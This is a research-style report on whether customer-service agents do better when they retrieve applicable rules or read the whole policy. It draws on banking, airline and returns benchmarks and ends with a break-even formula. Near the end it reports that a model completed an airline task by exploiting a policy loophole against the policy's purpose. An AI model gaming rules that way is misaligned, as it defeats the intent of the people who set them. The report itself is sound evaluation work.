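A model that isn't given a prohibition may violate it. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein describe a case in which a customer wanted to remove a passenger from a booking, which the airline forbids. A classifier allowed the change when it read the full transcript without the policy, but refused it when given the rule. The harm from such an error depends on what the action does, and it is greatest for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong person.

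When retrieval misses a permission or exception, the agent refuses needlessly. In τ-bench's basic economy case, a search might return the ban on changes but not the right to cancel within 24 hours. The agent would correctly refuse the change but never mention cancellation, and the customer would keep a ticket they can't use. A reviewer would see nothing wrong in the transcript, since the agent was polite and cited a real rule.

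A false match may lead the agent to follow the wrong procedure. In a legal example from *LexPath* (2026), a keyword search returned articles on food-safety violations that were on the right topic but served the wrong purpose for the query. Similarly, if a bank customer disputed a single charge and the search returned the procedure for stolen cards, an agent that followed it would cancel a card the customer still has.

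Many false matches do no harm because the model can identify which rules don't apply. Ngo and colleagues gave their models 20 articles when usually only one or two were needed, and the models still judged 73 to 78 of 82 statements correctly. Extra rules may do more harm with weaker models. In the German exam cases, Mistral-Small-3.2's essays scored 2.5 points lower with ten search results than with none. With a strong model, returning a few extra rules is therefore a low-risk way to avoid missing the right one, but this needs testing with a small model.

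It is less clear whether a wrong rule is worse than no rule. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein report that a mismatched policy was worse than none, but only in a side experiment with a much simpler classifier. Replacing the right rule with one from another case lowered the classifier's score by 0.268, while replacing it with a policy line with no real content lowered it by 0.165. In the main experiment, a random statement did better than nothing, with scores of 0.315 and 0.206. The study therefore doesn't settle whether an unsure selector should return its best guess or nothing.

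The last kind of error is a partial set, in which the selector finds some of the governing rules and misses others. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes how this happens in South Korean fire-safety law. An Act states the general duty, and citations lead from it through a decree and a rule to a technical standard that contains the measurements. Questions tend to share words with the Act, so the search returns the Act and misses the standard.

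Partial sets of rules are hard to notice because everything the agent has is correct and relevant. An agent that finds one good rule has less reason to search again or hand the case to a person than an agent that finds nothing. Partial sets can also be very common. With ten results, the basic search in the German exam cases found at least one cited provision in 80% of cases, but only 3.5% of the provisions overall.

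### Cases that need several rules

The chance that a selector misses at least one rule grows quickly with the number of rules a case needs. If a selector has an average recall of 90%, finding each of five rules with probability 0.9, and the misses are independent, it would find all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and miss at least one in 41% of cases. With nine rules, as in a typical RuleTrek case, it would find the full set only 39% of the time. To find all five rules in 95% of cases, it would have to find each one about 99% of the time.

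The selector's misses often aren't independent. If it misses each of the five rules in 10% of cases, the share of cases in which it finds all five can range from 50%, when no two misses fall in the same case, to 90%, when they all fall in the same cases. This is a good reason to keep rules that apply together in one document, or to fetch cross-referenced rules automatically, because the selector then tends to find all of them or none.

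It is also a reason to measure how often the selector found every governing rule, as well as average recall. In the housing-law test, the embedding search found at least one listed statute for 51% of questions but all of them for only 24%. The second measure is somewhat too strict, since some questions didn't need every listed statute, but the gap is still large.

### Searching for a rule or screening every provision

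Losses also multiply across the stages of a system, even when it needs to find only one rule. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, measured this in a tool that looks for conflicts in an American police department's written policies. A conflict is a pair of sections that an officer can't both follow, such as a requirement for two hours of annual training in one place and four in another. Finding conflicts differs from finding the rule for a customer's case, but both require finding logically relevant text that may not look similar.

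The team's first design takes each passage of a document, searches 19,737 passages for the most similar ones, and has a language model judge each pair. For conflicts, the search put the other half of the pair in its top ten 57.1% of the time. When handed both halves, the model recognised the conflict 73.1% of the time. Together, this gives

0.571 × 0.731 ≈ 0.418,

so the design should catch about 42% of conflicts. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. If the pairs that the search misses are also the ones that the model would misjudge, the true figure is higher, because the same pairs account for both losses.

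Baker's team tried a reranker, keyword search, longer result lists and different embeddings, but none solved the problem. One rule forbids narcotics officers to wear their uniform off duty, and another requires a uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither was among the 20 passages most similar to the other. Duplicate rules, which share most of their wording, were much easier to find, and the search found 84.6% of them.

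The second design uses a small model in place of similarity search. The model rewrites one document as a list of single-sentence requirements, then reads every section of the other document against the whole list and flags anything that might be related. A stronger model checks each flagged pair. This design found 16 of the 26 conflicts (61.5%).

Screening found about five more conflicts than the search design, but this advantage disappears when duplicates and merely related sections are also counted. Across all three types, screening found 47.2% of the pairs, while the search design found an estimated 45.7% with the same kind of judge and 52.5% with a different one. Screening every provision therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the text to be found is unlikely to share wording with the query, as is usually the case when the query is a customer's message and the text is a rule.

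Screening still missed ten of the 26 conflicts. The small model failed to flag six, and the stronger model mislabelled the other four. Part of the problem was the length of the lists, which averaged 614 requirements and reached 13,352. When the small model compared a section with only 16 requirements, the design found 88.5% of conflicts. In an earlier version, splitting the longest lists from about 6,000 requirements per call to about 1,500 raised the number of conflicts found from 12 to 17, at 2.3 times the cost. Screening removes the dependence on similarity, but the screening model has the same difficulty with long lists as a model with a long rule-set in its prompt.

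All these percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Baker and colleagues improved their prompts on the same 302 pairs they used for testing. Language models also assigned most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones.

The search design checked the whole library in five minutes for $13. The team estimated that screening one document against the library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80. A chat assistant would have far less to compare, because it would check one conversation, rather than thousands of sections, against the rule-set.

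## Direct comparisons of full context and retrieval, and the break-even point

A selector that misses many rules can still be the better choice if the model does even worse with the whole rule-set in its prompt. Two studies from 2026 each compared retrieval with full context on the same rules. In the simulated bank, GPT-5.2 completed about twice as many tasks when it searched the documents as when its prompt contained all of them. On 1,000 invented rules, a small model did slightly better with every rule in its prompt than with the best of three search methods, and clearly better than with the other two.

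### Search and full context in the simulated bank

The bank test has 97 tasks. On average, a task needs about ten tool calls and 18.6 of the 698 documents, or roughly 5,000 of the 195,000 tokens. The agent needs the documents for tools as well as rules, because it can use 51 of the bank's tools only after finding a document that names them. If it misses the document on closing a card, for example, it cannot close one.

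Shi and colleagues ran the agents with no documents, with all 698 in the system prompt, with search, and in a gold condition with exactly the documents each task needed. The search arm had several versions. In three of them the agent queried an index. In the fourth, the documents were files on a computer, and the agent looked through them by typing commands. These are the pass^1 scores, with each model's best search version:

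| Model | No documents | All 698 in the prompt | Best search | Gold condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | too long for its window | 24.7% | 39.7% |

The scores with no documents are above zero because two of the tasks check whether the agent admits that the bank has no information on something.

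The full prompt includes every document from the gold condition, so the 21 points that GPT-5.2 lost relative to that condition are due to the other 680 or so documents. Search also brought in plenty of irrelevant text. GPT-5.2 searched the indexes 17 to 20 times per task and got ten documents each time, though many were presumably repeats. With search, it still scored only 7 to 9 points below the gold condition.

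Full context also made the agent much less consistent. Dividing pass^2 by pass^1 gives the chance that an agent that has completed a task once will complete it again. For GPT-5.2, this was 19% with everything in the prompt and 66% with its best search. The agent therefore had a set of tasks it could usually do with search, whereas its successes with full context were scattered and unlikely to be repeated.

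#### What determined how well the search worked

The choice of index hardly mattered. The average success rate was about 17% with BM25 and with each of two embedding models, and neither adding a reranker nor returning 20 results per search instead of 10 changed it significantly. Searching through files gave an average of 19.2%, a small but statistically significant advantage.

The model writing the queries mattered much more. Shi and colleagues measured the share of needed documents that entered the context at any point in the conversation. With the same embedding index, the share was 57% for Claude Opus 4.5, 43% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, and 28% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. A retrieval test that uses fixed queries would not show this difference.

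GPT-5.2 found fewer of the needed documents than Opus did, but completed slightly more tasks. A customer would typically have waited one and a half to three minutes for each GPT-5.2 reply, compared with about 20 seconds for Opus. Searching accounted for a large part of the cost, since a GPT-5.2 run cost $1.00 to $2.15 with search and $0.24 in the gold condition.

#### Why agents failed

Even the best model failed 60% of the tasks in the gold condition. Shi and colleagues had a language model explain the failed runs from all the arms and then grouped the explanations. The four groups they describe cover a little under half of the failures:

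- In about 23%, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption it should have checked. Asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards.
- In about 14.5%, it misjudged how products affect each other. One credit card raises the interest on a linked savings account, and agents recommended the pair even though another savings account paid more by itself.
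- In about 5%, it did things in the wrong order.
- In about 4%, it believed the customer without checking. One customer said that the bank had approved all his disputes, and many agents paid out the credits while the system still listed a dispute as under review.

Working out the right order of actions is hard for both designs. In one task, the customer asks to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account. Closing the current account would also leave the customer with only a 12-day-old account, and the bank requires one at least 14 days old before it will open the new savings account. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before closing the old ones. A search for how to close a savings account might not return the conditions for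 opening a business account. With full context, both rules are in the prompt from the start, but the agent still has to connect them before it acts on the first request.

### Scores since March 2026

Barres (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, reported in May that the best pass^1 had risen from 25.5% to 37.4% in two months. By December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with the developers' scores. If they are, the best agents now score higher when they have to find the documents than any agent did in March when given the documents.

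The leaderboard gives one score per model, for agents that have to search the knowledge base, so it doesn't show how the newest models would do with all 698 documents in the prompt. They may well have improved at that too, since models released in 2026 can follow far longer lists of instructions than earlier ones could. The large advantage for search was measured on GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models, and its size may be different for newer models.

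Part of the remaining difficulty may come from how the documents are written. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a BM25 index of the bank's documents, and it succeeded in 24.8% of attempts. Success rose to 39.7% when it could also search a store of short "when–then" rules. After each failed attempt, the agent had seen the correct sequence of actions and written one rule, along with a question that a future agent might ask when it needed that rule.

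This resembles indexing past cases with the rules that settled them. The size of the gain is weak evidence of how much the system would help with new cases, though, because the agent attempted each task four times, and a rule written after the first failure could supply the answer on a later attempt. Tablan and his co-authors also work for the company that makes the memory system.

### A thousand invented rules

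*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a benchmark built from 4.94 million invented rules, such as "If A is a tiny cat, it has 4 strong horns." No model could know these rules from training or guess them from common sense. The rules never contradict each other, and each is written in both English and logical notation. Some questions need a single rule, some combine up to eight independent rules, and some need a chain of up to four steps.

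Only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran both designs. In the full-context arm, it read the whole rule-set. In the retrieval arm, the software searched once, with the question as the query, and the model read the top 100 rules. With 1,000 rules in the set, the model averaged 30.3% with full context, 21.2% with BM25 and 25.1% with embedding search. A hybrid of the two searches reached 28.6%, which is close enough to 30.3% for chance to explain the gap. The breakdown by question type, averaged over both notations, also looks much more like a tie than a win for either side:

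| Question type | All 1,000 rules in the prompt | Hybrid search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rule | 71% | 72% |
| 2–4 independent rules | 63% | 57% |
| 5–8 independent rules | 27% | 33% |
| Chain of two steps | 17% | 8% |
| Chain of three steps | 3% | 0% |
| Chain of four steps | 0% | 2% |

With 2,000 rules, full context averaged about 26% overall and hybrid search about 27%. The team couldn't test full context with more rules because the graphics card ran out of memory.

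Search cut the rules in the prompt by 90% but helped less than might be expected, mostly because it left out rules the model needed. When Yu and colleagues gave the same model only 100 rules that always included the right ones, it averaged 45.2%. A hybrid search also gave it 100 rules, but these included on average only 76–79% of the ones it needed. The unneeded rules that a search returns also tend to resemble the question, which may make them harder to ignore.

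Much stronger models did far better with all 1,000 rules in the prompt. GPT-5.1 averaged 68%, GPT-5.5 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 78%. These averages weight the question types differently, and on the same basis Qwen2.5-7B scored 35%. Three models, including GPT-5.1, also answered with only the needed rules in the prompt and scored between 74% and 90%. The team did not test the stronger models with retrieval, so its effect on them has to be estimated.

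### Why chains of rules are so hard

One four-step question asks how many muddy livers a medium duck has after a huge cat believes it. A medium duck starts with ten. An animal that is believed enters the royal court, an animal in the royal court becomes severely depressed, and a severely depressed animal gets two eternal souls. Each eternal soul it gains adds three muddy livers, so the answer is 16.

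The question mentions ducks, livers and believing but not courts, depression or souls, so a search based on it has little chance of finding the rules in the middle of the chain. A reader has to apply the rule about believing before they can tell that the rule about royal courts matters. The same is true of the bank's 48-hour wait for a new card, which depends on the account's tier.

With full context, the model has every rule but has to follow the chain by itself. In one example, a model answered with the number of "ashen frosts" a fox starts with and missed the chain, set off by the fox's surroundings, that removes six of them. In another, a model treated a gain of three fins as a gain of one.

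Some of the recorded errors are more debatable. On the duck question, one model concluded that the duck "gets" eternal souls but stopped there because the last rule applies to an animal that "gains" one. Yu and colleagues count this as a mistake, but in a contract or a bank's policy the two verbs might well mean different things. RuleWorld therefore probably makes models look somewhat worse at following chains of rules than they are.

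#### Searching more than once

One remedy is to search again after each step. Yu and colleagues tried two standard ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 rules, allowing each up to four searches. IRCoT alternates between reasoning and searching. The other method, modelled on ReAct, lets the model decide what to search for next.

They scored 20.0% and 18.0%, while a single hybrid search scored 19.4%. IRCoT improved the search itself, but this barely affected the answers. For a question that needs n rules, the share of those rules found in the first n results rose from about 22% to 28%. The result may not apply to stronger models, because writing a good second query requires getting the first step right, which a model of this size often fails to do. The agents in the bank also searched many times, with much better results.

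### Selecting rules again during reasoning

The same team built DynaRule, which moves the search inside the model. When a language model produces a token, its attention mechanism compares a query vector with the key vector of each earlier token and draws information from the value vectors of the best matches. DynaRule adds a key and a value for each rule, so the model can attend to a rule much as it attends to a word in its prompt.

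Small trained adapters convert an embedding of each rule into a key and a value. At one chosen layer, the software compares the question with all the rule keys and keeps the 100 best matches. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to produce a special marker whenever it needs rules for a new step. The model's internal state at that marker becomes a new query, and the rules this query selects replace the old ones. In the duck example, the second query comes after the model has written that the duck is in the royal court, so it can match the rule about royal courts.

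DynaRule averaged 84.8% with 1,000 rules and 57.0% with 10,000. Comparing it with ordinary search isn't quite fair, because DynaRule was trained on about 111,000 RuleWorld questions and the search methods weren't trained on any. A better comparison is SR-KI, an earlier system trained on the same data. It also selects rules inside the model, but only once per question. With 1,000 rules, the two systems scored 99% and 98% on questions that need one rule, but on three-step chains DynaRule scored 63% and SR-KI 18%. This is the study's clearest evidence that a selector should run again as the facts develop.

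A third system, KBLaM, makes every rule available inside the model without selecting any, so it is a kind of full-context design. With 1,000 rules, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 62.7% for SR-KI, which selects once. With 2,000 rules, KBLaM fell to about 20%, while SR-KI scored 58%. Part of KBLaM's drop may be due to its training, since the team trained both systems with 1,000 rules at a time and KBLaM may not handle more rules than it was trained with.

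Most companies couldn't use DynaRule today because it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't offer through their usual interfaces. It also compresses each rule into a few vectors, which may work for a one-line rule but is riskier for a policy with three exceptions. Even with short rules, it answered only 14–24% of four-step questions correctly when there were 10,000 rules. With rules it hadn't trained on, its average at that size was 50.2%.

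### A break-even condition

Both studies measured how well models do with all the rules and with exactly the right ones, and the bank study also measured how they do with none. In RuleWorld, a model with no rules should score close to zero, because it could only guess. These three scores can be used to estimate how good a selector has to be before retrieval beats full context. The formula below was derived for this report and simplifies a good deal.

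Let F be the success rate with the full rule-set in the prompt, N the success rate with no rules, and G the success rate in the gold condition. Let r be the chance that the selector finds all the rules a case needs. Suppose that the model does as well as in the gold condition when the selector finds everything, and as badly as with no rules when it misses anything. Then

success with retrieval = r × G + (1 − r) × N.

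Retrieval wins when this is greater than F. Provided G is greater than N, rearranging gives

r > (F − N) / (G − N).

The right-hand side is the share of the rules' possible benefit that full-context prompting already provides. If giving a model the whole rule-set achieves 90% of the improvement that perfectly selected rules would bring over no rules, the selector has to succeed more than 90% of the time to do better.

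| Model and test | N | F | G | Break-even r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, bank | 1.0% | 11.9% | 32.7% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, bank | 0.8% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, bank | 1.3% | 8.8% | 36.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1, RuleWorld | assumed 0% | 68% | 74–90% | 0.76–0.92 |

In the bank, putting all the rules in context gave only a fifth to a third of the possible benefit, so even poor retrieval could beat it. In RuleWorld, GPT-5.1 got most of the benefit with all the rules in context, so retrieval would have to be very good to do better.

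The available search methods did not reach that level. The share of cases in which a selector finds every applicable rule can't exceed its average recall, and the best average recall with 1,000 rules was 79%, even with 100 rules returned. Returning 100 rules also doesn't recreate the gold condition, because the model still has to pick out the applicable ones. GPT-5.1 scored about 79% with a set of 100 rules that included the right ones. Using that score as G puts the break-even at 0.86, which none of the three search methods could reach. Retrieval would therefore probably have lowered GPT-5.1's score on RuleWorld, although this projection is untested.

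The same calculation fits the near-tie for Qwen2.5-7B. Its F was 30.3% and its score with 100 rules was 45.2%, so the break-even point is 0.67. Hybrid search had an average recall of 76–79% and must have found the complete set somewhat less often, which puts it close to the break-even point.

The two tests differ in several ways that could explain why full context did so much worse in the bank test. A RuleWorld rule is about a dozen words long, so 1,000 of them take up perhaps 15,000 tokens, less than a tenth the length of the bank's documents. A RuleWorld answer requires a short piece of reasoning, while a bank task requires a conversation with about ten tool calls. The bank's agents could also rewrite their queries without limit, but the main RuleWorld test allowed only one search. Because all of these things varied together, the studies don't show how much each one contributed.

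#### When the model already knows the rules

N is close to zero in the bank, and presumably in RuleWorld too, because the rules are invented. It can be much higher for published rules. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (Baldwin and Ghanavati, 2026) tested five models on 42 questions about the EU AI Act and two well-known sets of guidance on AI risks. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and gpt-5-mini averaged 4.38 without seeing any of the documents.

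Giving the models text retrieved through a knowledge graph, a network of the requirements in the documents and the links between them, raised the five models' average ratings by 0.17 to 0.55 points. The gains were largest on questions that required exact quotations. The smaller models gave worse answers when they explored the graph by themselves.

A high N lowers the break-even because the model often gets the case right even when retrieval misses the rule. If F is 68% and G is 80%, the break-even is 0.85 when N is zero and 0.60 when N is 50%. With a bank's private card policy, N is close to zero, so nearly every miss leads to an error.

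#### When the agent has to succeed every time

The break-even point also depends on how much consistency a company needs. If the agent has to complete the same task in two independent attempts, the formula uses pass^2 scores. For GPT-5.2 in the bank, these were 0.2% with no documents, 2.2% with all of them and 24.2% in the gold condition. Here r is the chance that the search finds everything in both attempts. That is less likely than finding everything once, but the break-even point also falls by about three quarters, from 0.34 to about 0.08. Full context looked bad in the bank on average, and it looks far worse when a company needs a dependable agent.

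### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a selector that finds nine of ten rules the same as one that finds none, and the bank results show that this can underestimate success. With its best embedding search, GPT-5.2 received 45% of the needed documents on average, so it can have had the complete set in at most 45% of cases. The formula therefore predicts a success rate of at most 15%, but the actual rate was 24.7%. The agent must have completed many tasks without all the documents listed as needed. Perhaps some documents only served to rule out products that it never considered.

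When a case needs many documents, it therefore makes more sense to read r as the chance that the search finds enough of them, but recall is then no longer a good estimate of r.

Rules that are close to the right one can help too. In the airline test with the small Qwen model, where r was only 0.07, the formula predicts a score of 0.23 with the top search result, but the model scored 0.58. Developers who relied on the formula would have abandoned a selector that was working, at least for a decision with three possible answers.

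Wrong or incomplete retrieval results can also do harm that the formula leaves out. In one of the bank's tasks, a customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. Under the policy, the agent must check several conditions, ask for the reason and, if the customer has had the card for at least two years, offer to waive the fee for a year. An agent that finds only the instructions for closing a card might close it without making the offer, which this customer would have accepted. An agent with no documents couldn't close the card, because it would never learn the name of the tool for doing so. Both agents would score zero, but only the first would have closed the card and lost the bank a customer.

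A company that can put a price on such errors can use costs instead of success rates. Let c_F, c_N and c_G be the average cost of errors per case with the full rule-set, with the needed rules missing and with exactly the right rules. By the same reasoning, retrieval is cheaper when

r > (c_N − c_F) / (c_N − c_G).

Suppose errors cost an average of $2 per case with full context and $1 when retrieval finds the right rules. If they cost $3 when retrieval misses a rule, retrieval is less expensive overall once it finds the right rules in more than half of cases. If they cost $10, because the agent sometimes sends money to the wrong person, retrieval has to succeed about 89% of the time to break even. A search good enough for questions about savings rates may therefore be too unreliable for payments, even at the same bank with the same model.

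## Rules whose applicability takes judgement

The break-even calculation assumes that someone can say which rules apply to a case. People who have read the whole rule-set still disagree about whether some rules apply, and neither a better search nor a longer context window will settle the disagreement.

### Three kinds of trigger

Amazon's return policy accepts most products within 30 days of delivery if they are still in "original or unused condition". *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents on clauses like this one. In one case, a customer opened a pair of headphones, tested them for about two hours and now wants to return them. The agent can tell from the order record whether 30 days have passed, but not whether the headphones still count as unused.

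The easiest triggers depend on a fact already in the conversation. If a customer writes that they bought a ticket this morning, a rule about purchases in the last 24 hours applies, provided the customer is right. Other triggers depend on a fact the agent has to look up, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The agent has to realise that the fact matters and find it, but can then tell whether the rule applies. A third kind of trigger contains an evaluative term, such as "reasonable", "vulnerable" or "emergency". An agent can know every fact about the case and still have to decide whether the term fits.

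Program code handles factual triggers well. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a model that turned the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into 16 coded rules in a single call. The code passed 32 of 33 hand-written checks. A shop can also make an evaluative term checkable by defining it, for example by treating any item with a broken seal as used. But it would then turn away a customer who broke the seal and found the wrong product inside.

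The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, which belong to what Hart called the core of settled meaning. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in the penumbra, where logic alone can't settle whether the rule applies and someone has to decide. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules their open texture and argued that better drafting can't remove it, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts.

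### When a selector needs the rule in order to find it

Suppose a woman writes to her bank's assistant that her husband always dealt with the bank, and asks how to take his name off their joint account. The bank's rule-set contains five relevant texts, each in a different document:

- To remove someone from a joint account, get both holders' signatures.
- If an account holder has died, ask for the death certificate instead of a signature.
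- Don't change a vulnerable customer's accounts over chat. Offer a call with the specialist team.
- "Vulnerable" includes anyone who is seriously ill or recently bereaved.
- Rules on vulnerable customers override account procedures.

Her message shares most of its wording with the first text, so a similarity search will probably return that text. If her husband has died, an agent that follows it will ask her for his signature.

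She hasn't said that he died. Someone who had read the other four texts might notice the past tense and ask, but a selector that hasn't read them has no reason to treat the tense as important. Knowing that he had died would lead the selector to the rule, but it would have to read the rule to learn that his death matters. The agent can't assume that he died either, since the couple may be divorcing.

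Even after the agent learns of the death, a search for rules about it would find the second text but could easily miss the third, which never mentions death. Only the definition connects the two. The last text mentions neither deaths nor joint accounts, so a search based on the facts about this customer is unlikely to find it. Without it, an agent that has found both the death procedure and the rule on vulnerable customers can't tell which to follow.

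Full-context prompting avoids this circularity because all five texts are in the prompt before the message arrives, although the model can still miss the clue. A selector can avoid it too if it reads the whole rule-set. *CAST* (2026) uses a rule extractor that receives all the rules at every turn, along with the latest message or tool result, and returns the relevant ones. Its prompt limits it to rules "directly relevant" to that latest input, and to prerequisites that the input implicates. An extractor could follow this prompt correctly and still leave out the rules on death and vulnerability after the woman's first message. For rule-sets like this one, a selector needs a third label, besides "applies" and "doesn't apply", for rules that depend on a fact not yet established.

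### How much people and models disagree

When Gupta and colleagues built DialGuide, they showed annotators a conversation with the "if" parts of ten guidelines and asked which were relevant. Three people judged each guideline. Their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is defined as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means the annotators always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended 0.8 for reliable data and about 0.67 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions.

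An alpha of 0.67 here means that the three annotators split two to one on roughly 21% of the guidelines. About 30% of the guidelines ended up with the label "relevant", so two labels drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. At this alpha, two annotators differed on about 0.33 × 42%, or 14%, of the guidelines. In a two-to-one split, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, so the share of guidelines with a split vote is about 14% × 3/2, or 21%.

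Gupta's team kept the majority label, which hides these disagreements. A selector's choice counted as wrong if it matched the minority label, so some of the errors in DialGuide's retrieval scores may be defensible readings. These triggers also came from casual chat, where nobody had money at stake.

Models disagree more when the rules are vaguer. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five open-weight models whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to do so in more than 85%. The models were judging compliance, which is hard to separate from applicability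 here. If someone asks for a soup recipe, a model has to decide whether a rule about humanity's benefit applies to the reply before judging whether the reply complies.

#### Identical returns, different outcomes

Borkakoty and colleagues measured how such disagreements affect customers. They used GPT-4.1 to look for ambiguous clauses in Amazon's policy, and two people checked the results. They then had a model write return requests that depended on those clauses, kept 40, and paired each with ten customer personalities to make 400 scenarios. Each of four models handled every scenario with the policy in context, while GPT-4o mini played the customer. A conversation could end in a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, a transfer to a human or the customer giving up.

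All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. In 13.3%, they reached four different ones. Individual models were inconsistent too. The team ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and compared the runs in pairs:

| Model | Two runs of the same model reached the same outcome |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% |

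GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed in 21.1% of these scenarios, which is close to chance. Across all four models, 34% of conversations ended in a full refund, 18% in a refusal, 16% in a transfer and the rest in something else. Two agents that picked outcomes at random in those proportions would agree about 20% of the time.

These figures overstate how often ordinary returns are contested, because the team selected unstable cases. It ran one model three times on 60 candidate tasks, kept all 35 whose outcome varied, and added only five of the 25 stable ones. The simulated customer also behaved differently from run to run, which accounts for some of the variation. Some of the ambiguities concern what should follow from a rule, not whether it applies. For example, the policy forbids putting items from different orders in one return, but doesn't specify what happens if a customer does so. Also, none of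 the four models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

The cases do seem open, though. Three people, shown only the task and the policies, listed the outcomes they considered plausible for ten of the tasks. They found an average of 4.1 per task and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten.

The team also paired 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench with rules based on Ryanair's real policies, this time without selecting for unstable results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose different outcomes in 47% of 100 scenarios. Some of those differences may be small, since merging outcomes with nearly the same meaning cut the number of scenarios in which GPT-5's own answers differed from 46 to 23.

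### Whether full context helps a model weigh rules

The main argument for full context is that a model that can see every rule can weigh the rules against each other and infer their purpose. Purpose can matter even when the words are clear. In a 1958 reply to Hart, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park would stop a town from mounting a wartime truck there as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but the ban was presumably about traffic. A model that can also see the park's rules on noise and children's play areas has a better chance of inferring that purpose than one that has retrieved only the ban.

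Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, tested how well models weigh rules. They took simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, then made them more complicated, in some cases by adding exceptions, conflicts or overriding priorities. Each of the 96 questions describes a situation that needs five of these rules, and the model is given 200 of them.

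Eleven models did poorly when a judge model scored their answers out of 100. The best average was 53.8, which GPT-5.5 got on questions whose rules all came from the same kind of source. In 72% of all answers, the model left out at least one rule it needed to cite. Of the six rule types, models had the most trouble with rules that have exceptions, and applied only 34.6% of them correctly. They scored lowest on questions about which rule takes priority, one of seven question types.

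Unneeded rules in the context cause some of these failures. When MiniMax-M2.7 received only the five rules it needed, it cited 84.8% of them and scored 40.5. When it received all 200, it cited 58.5% of those five and scored 25.4. But 40.5 is still low, and models mishandled an exception or conflict in 57% of the answers that cited all five rules.

The test probably understates how well current agents perform, because the team switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever it could, and reasoning should help a model weigh rules. The test also didn't include retrieval, so we can't tell from it whether a real selector would have done better than putting all the rules in context. The 200 rules come from unrelated documents, so they have no common purpose for a model to infer.

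There is even less evidence about how well models grasp a policy's purpose. The agents in DRIP-R could read the whole policy but still disagreed about its purpose. Borkakoty and colleagues also mention a τ²-bench airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 completed in a valid but unintended way, by exploiting a loophole in the policy. The benchmark puts the whole policy in context, so seeing all the rules may have helped the model get around their purpose.

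### Whether a separate step improves the judgement

The best argument for retrieval here is that selecting rules can produce an explicit verdict on each one, which a person can inspect. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that does this before an agent changes a database. One model call turns the policy into yes-or-no questions. A second writes a logical expression for each tool, which combines the answers and is true when the policy allows the tool call. If the system makes a bad decision, a developer can see whether a wrong answer or a wrong expression caused it.

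Breaking the decision up like this also shows how the system handles doubt, a choice that usually stays hidden. The system counts an answer as yes if the model gives "yes" a probability above 5%. If the question were whether a customer is cancelling because of an emergency, a probability of 30% would count as a yes. That might suit a small refund but not a large payment, so a company should set the threshold separately for each rule.

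It is less clear whether explicit verdicts are more accurate. In the Parlant tests, the selector chose exactly the right guidelines more often when it reasoned in writing before scoring them. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *ADAGUARD*, where they trained a small model to judge an input separately against each policy in a list. On kinds of policy absent from its training, written reasoning raised F1 from 86.6 to 88.2. Across all the tests, it raised the average time per input from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. Reasoning only about the policies the model rated as difficult also gave an F1 of 88.2, and took 7.5 seconds. This model was looking for violations, so the result may not carry over to judging which rules apply.

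These benefits are also available when the whole rule-set is in the prompt, because the model can still write down which rules apply before it acts, as the models in RuleWeaver had to. *PolicyGuard* (2026) combines the two approaches in a checker for airline agents, which receives a checklist for the tool in question but treats the full policy text as authoritative. A plain similarity search, however, returns only a score, with no reason that a reviewer could dispute. The benefits are therefore a stronger reason to require a written verdict on applicability than to use retrieval.

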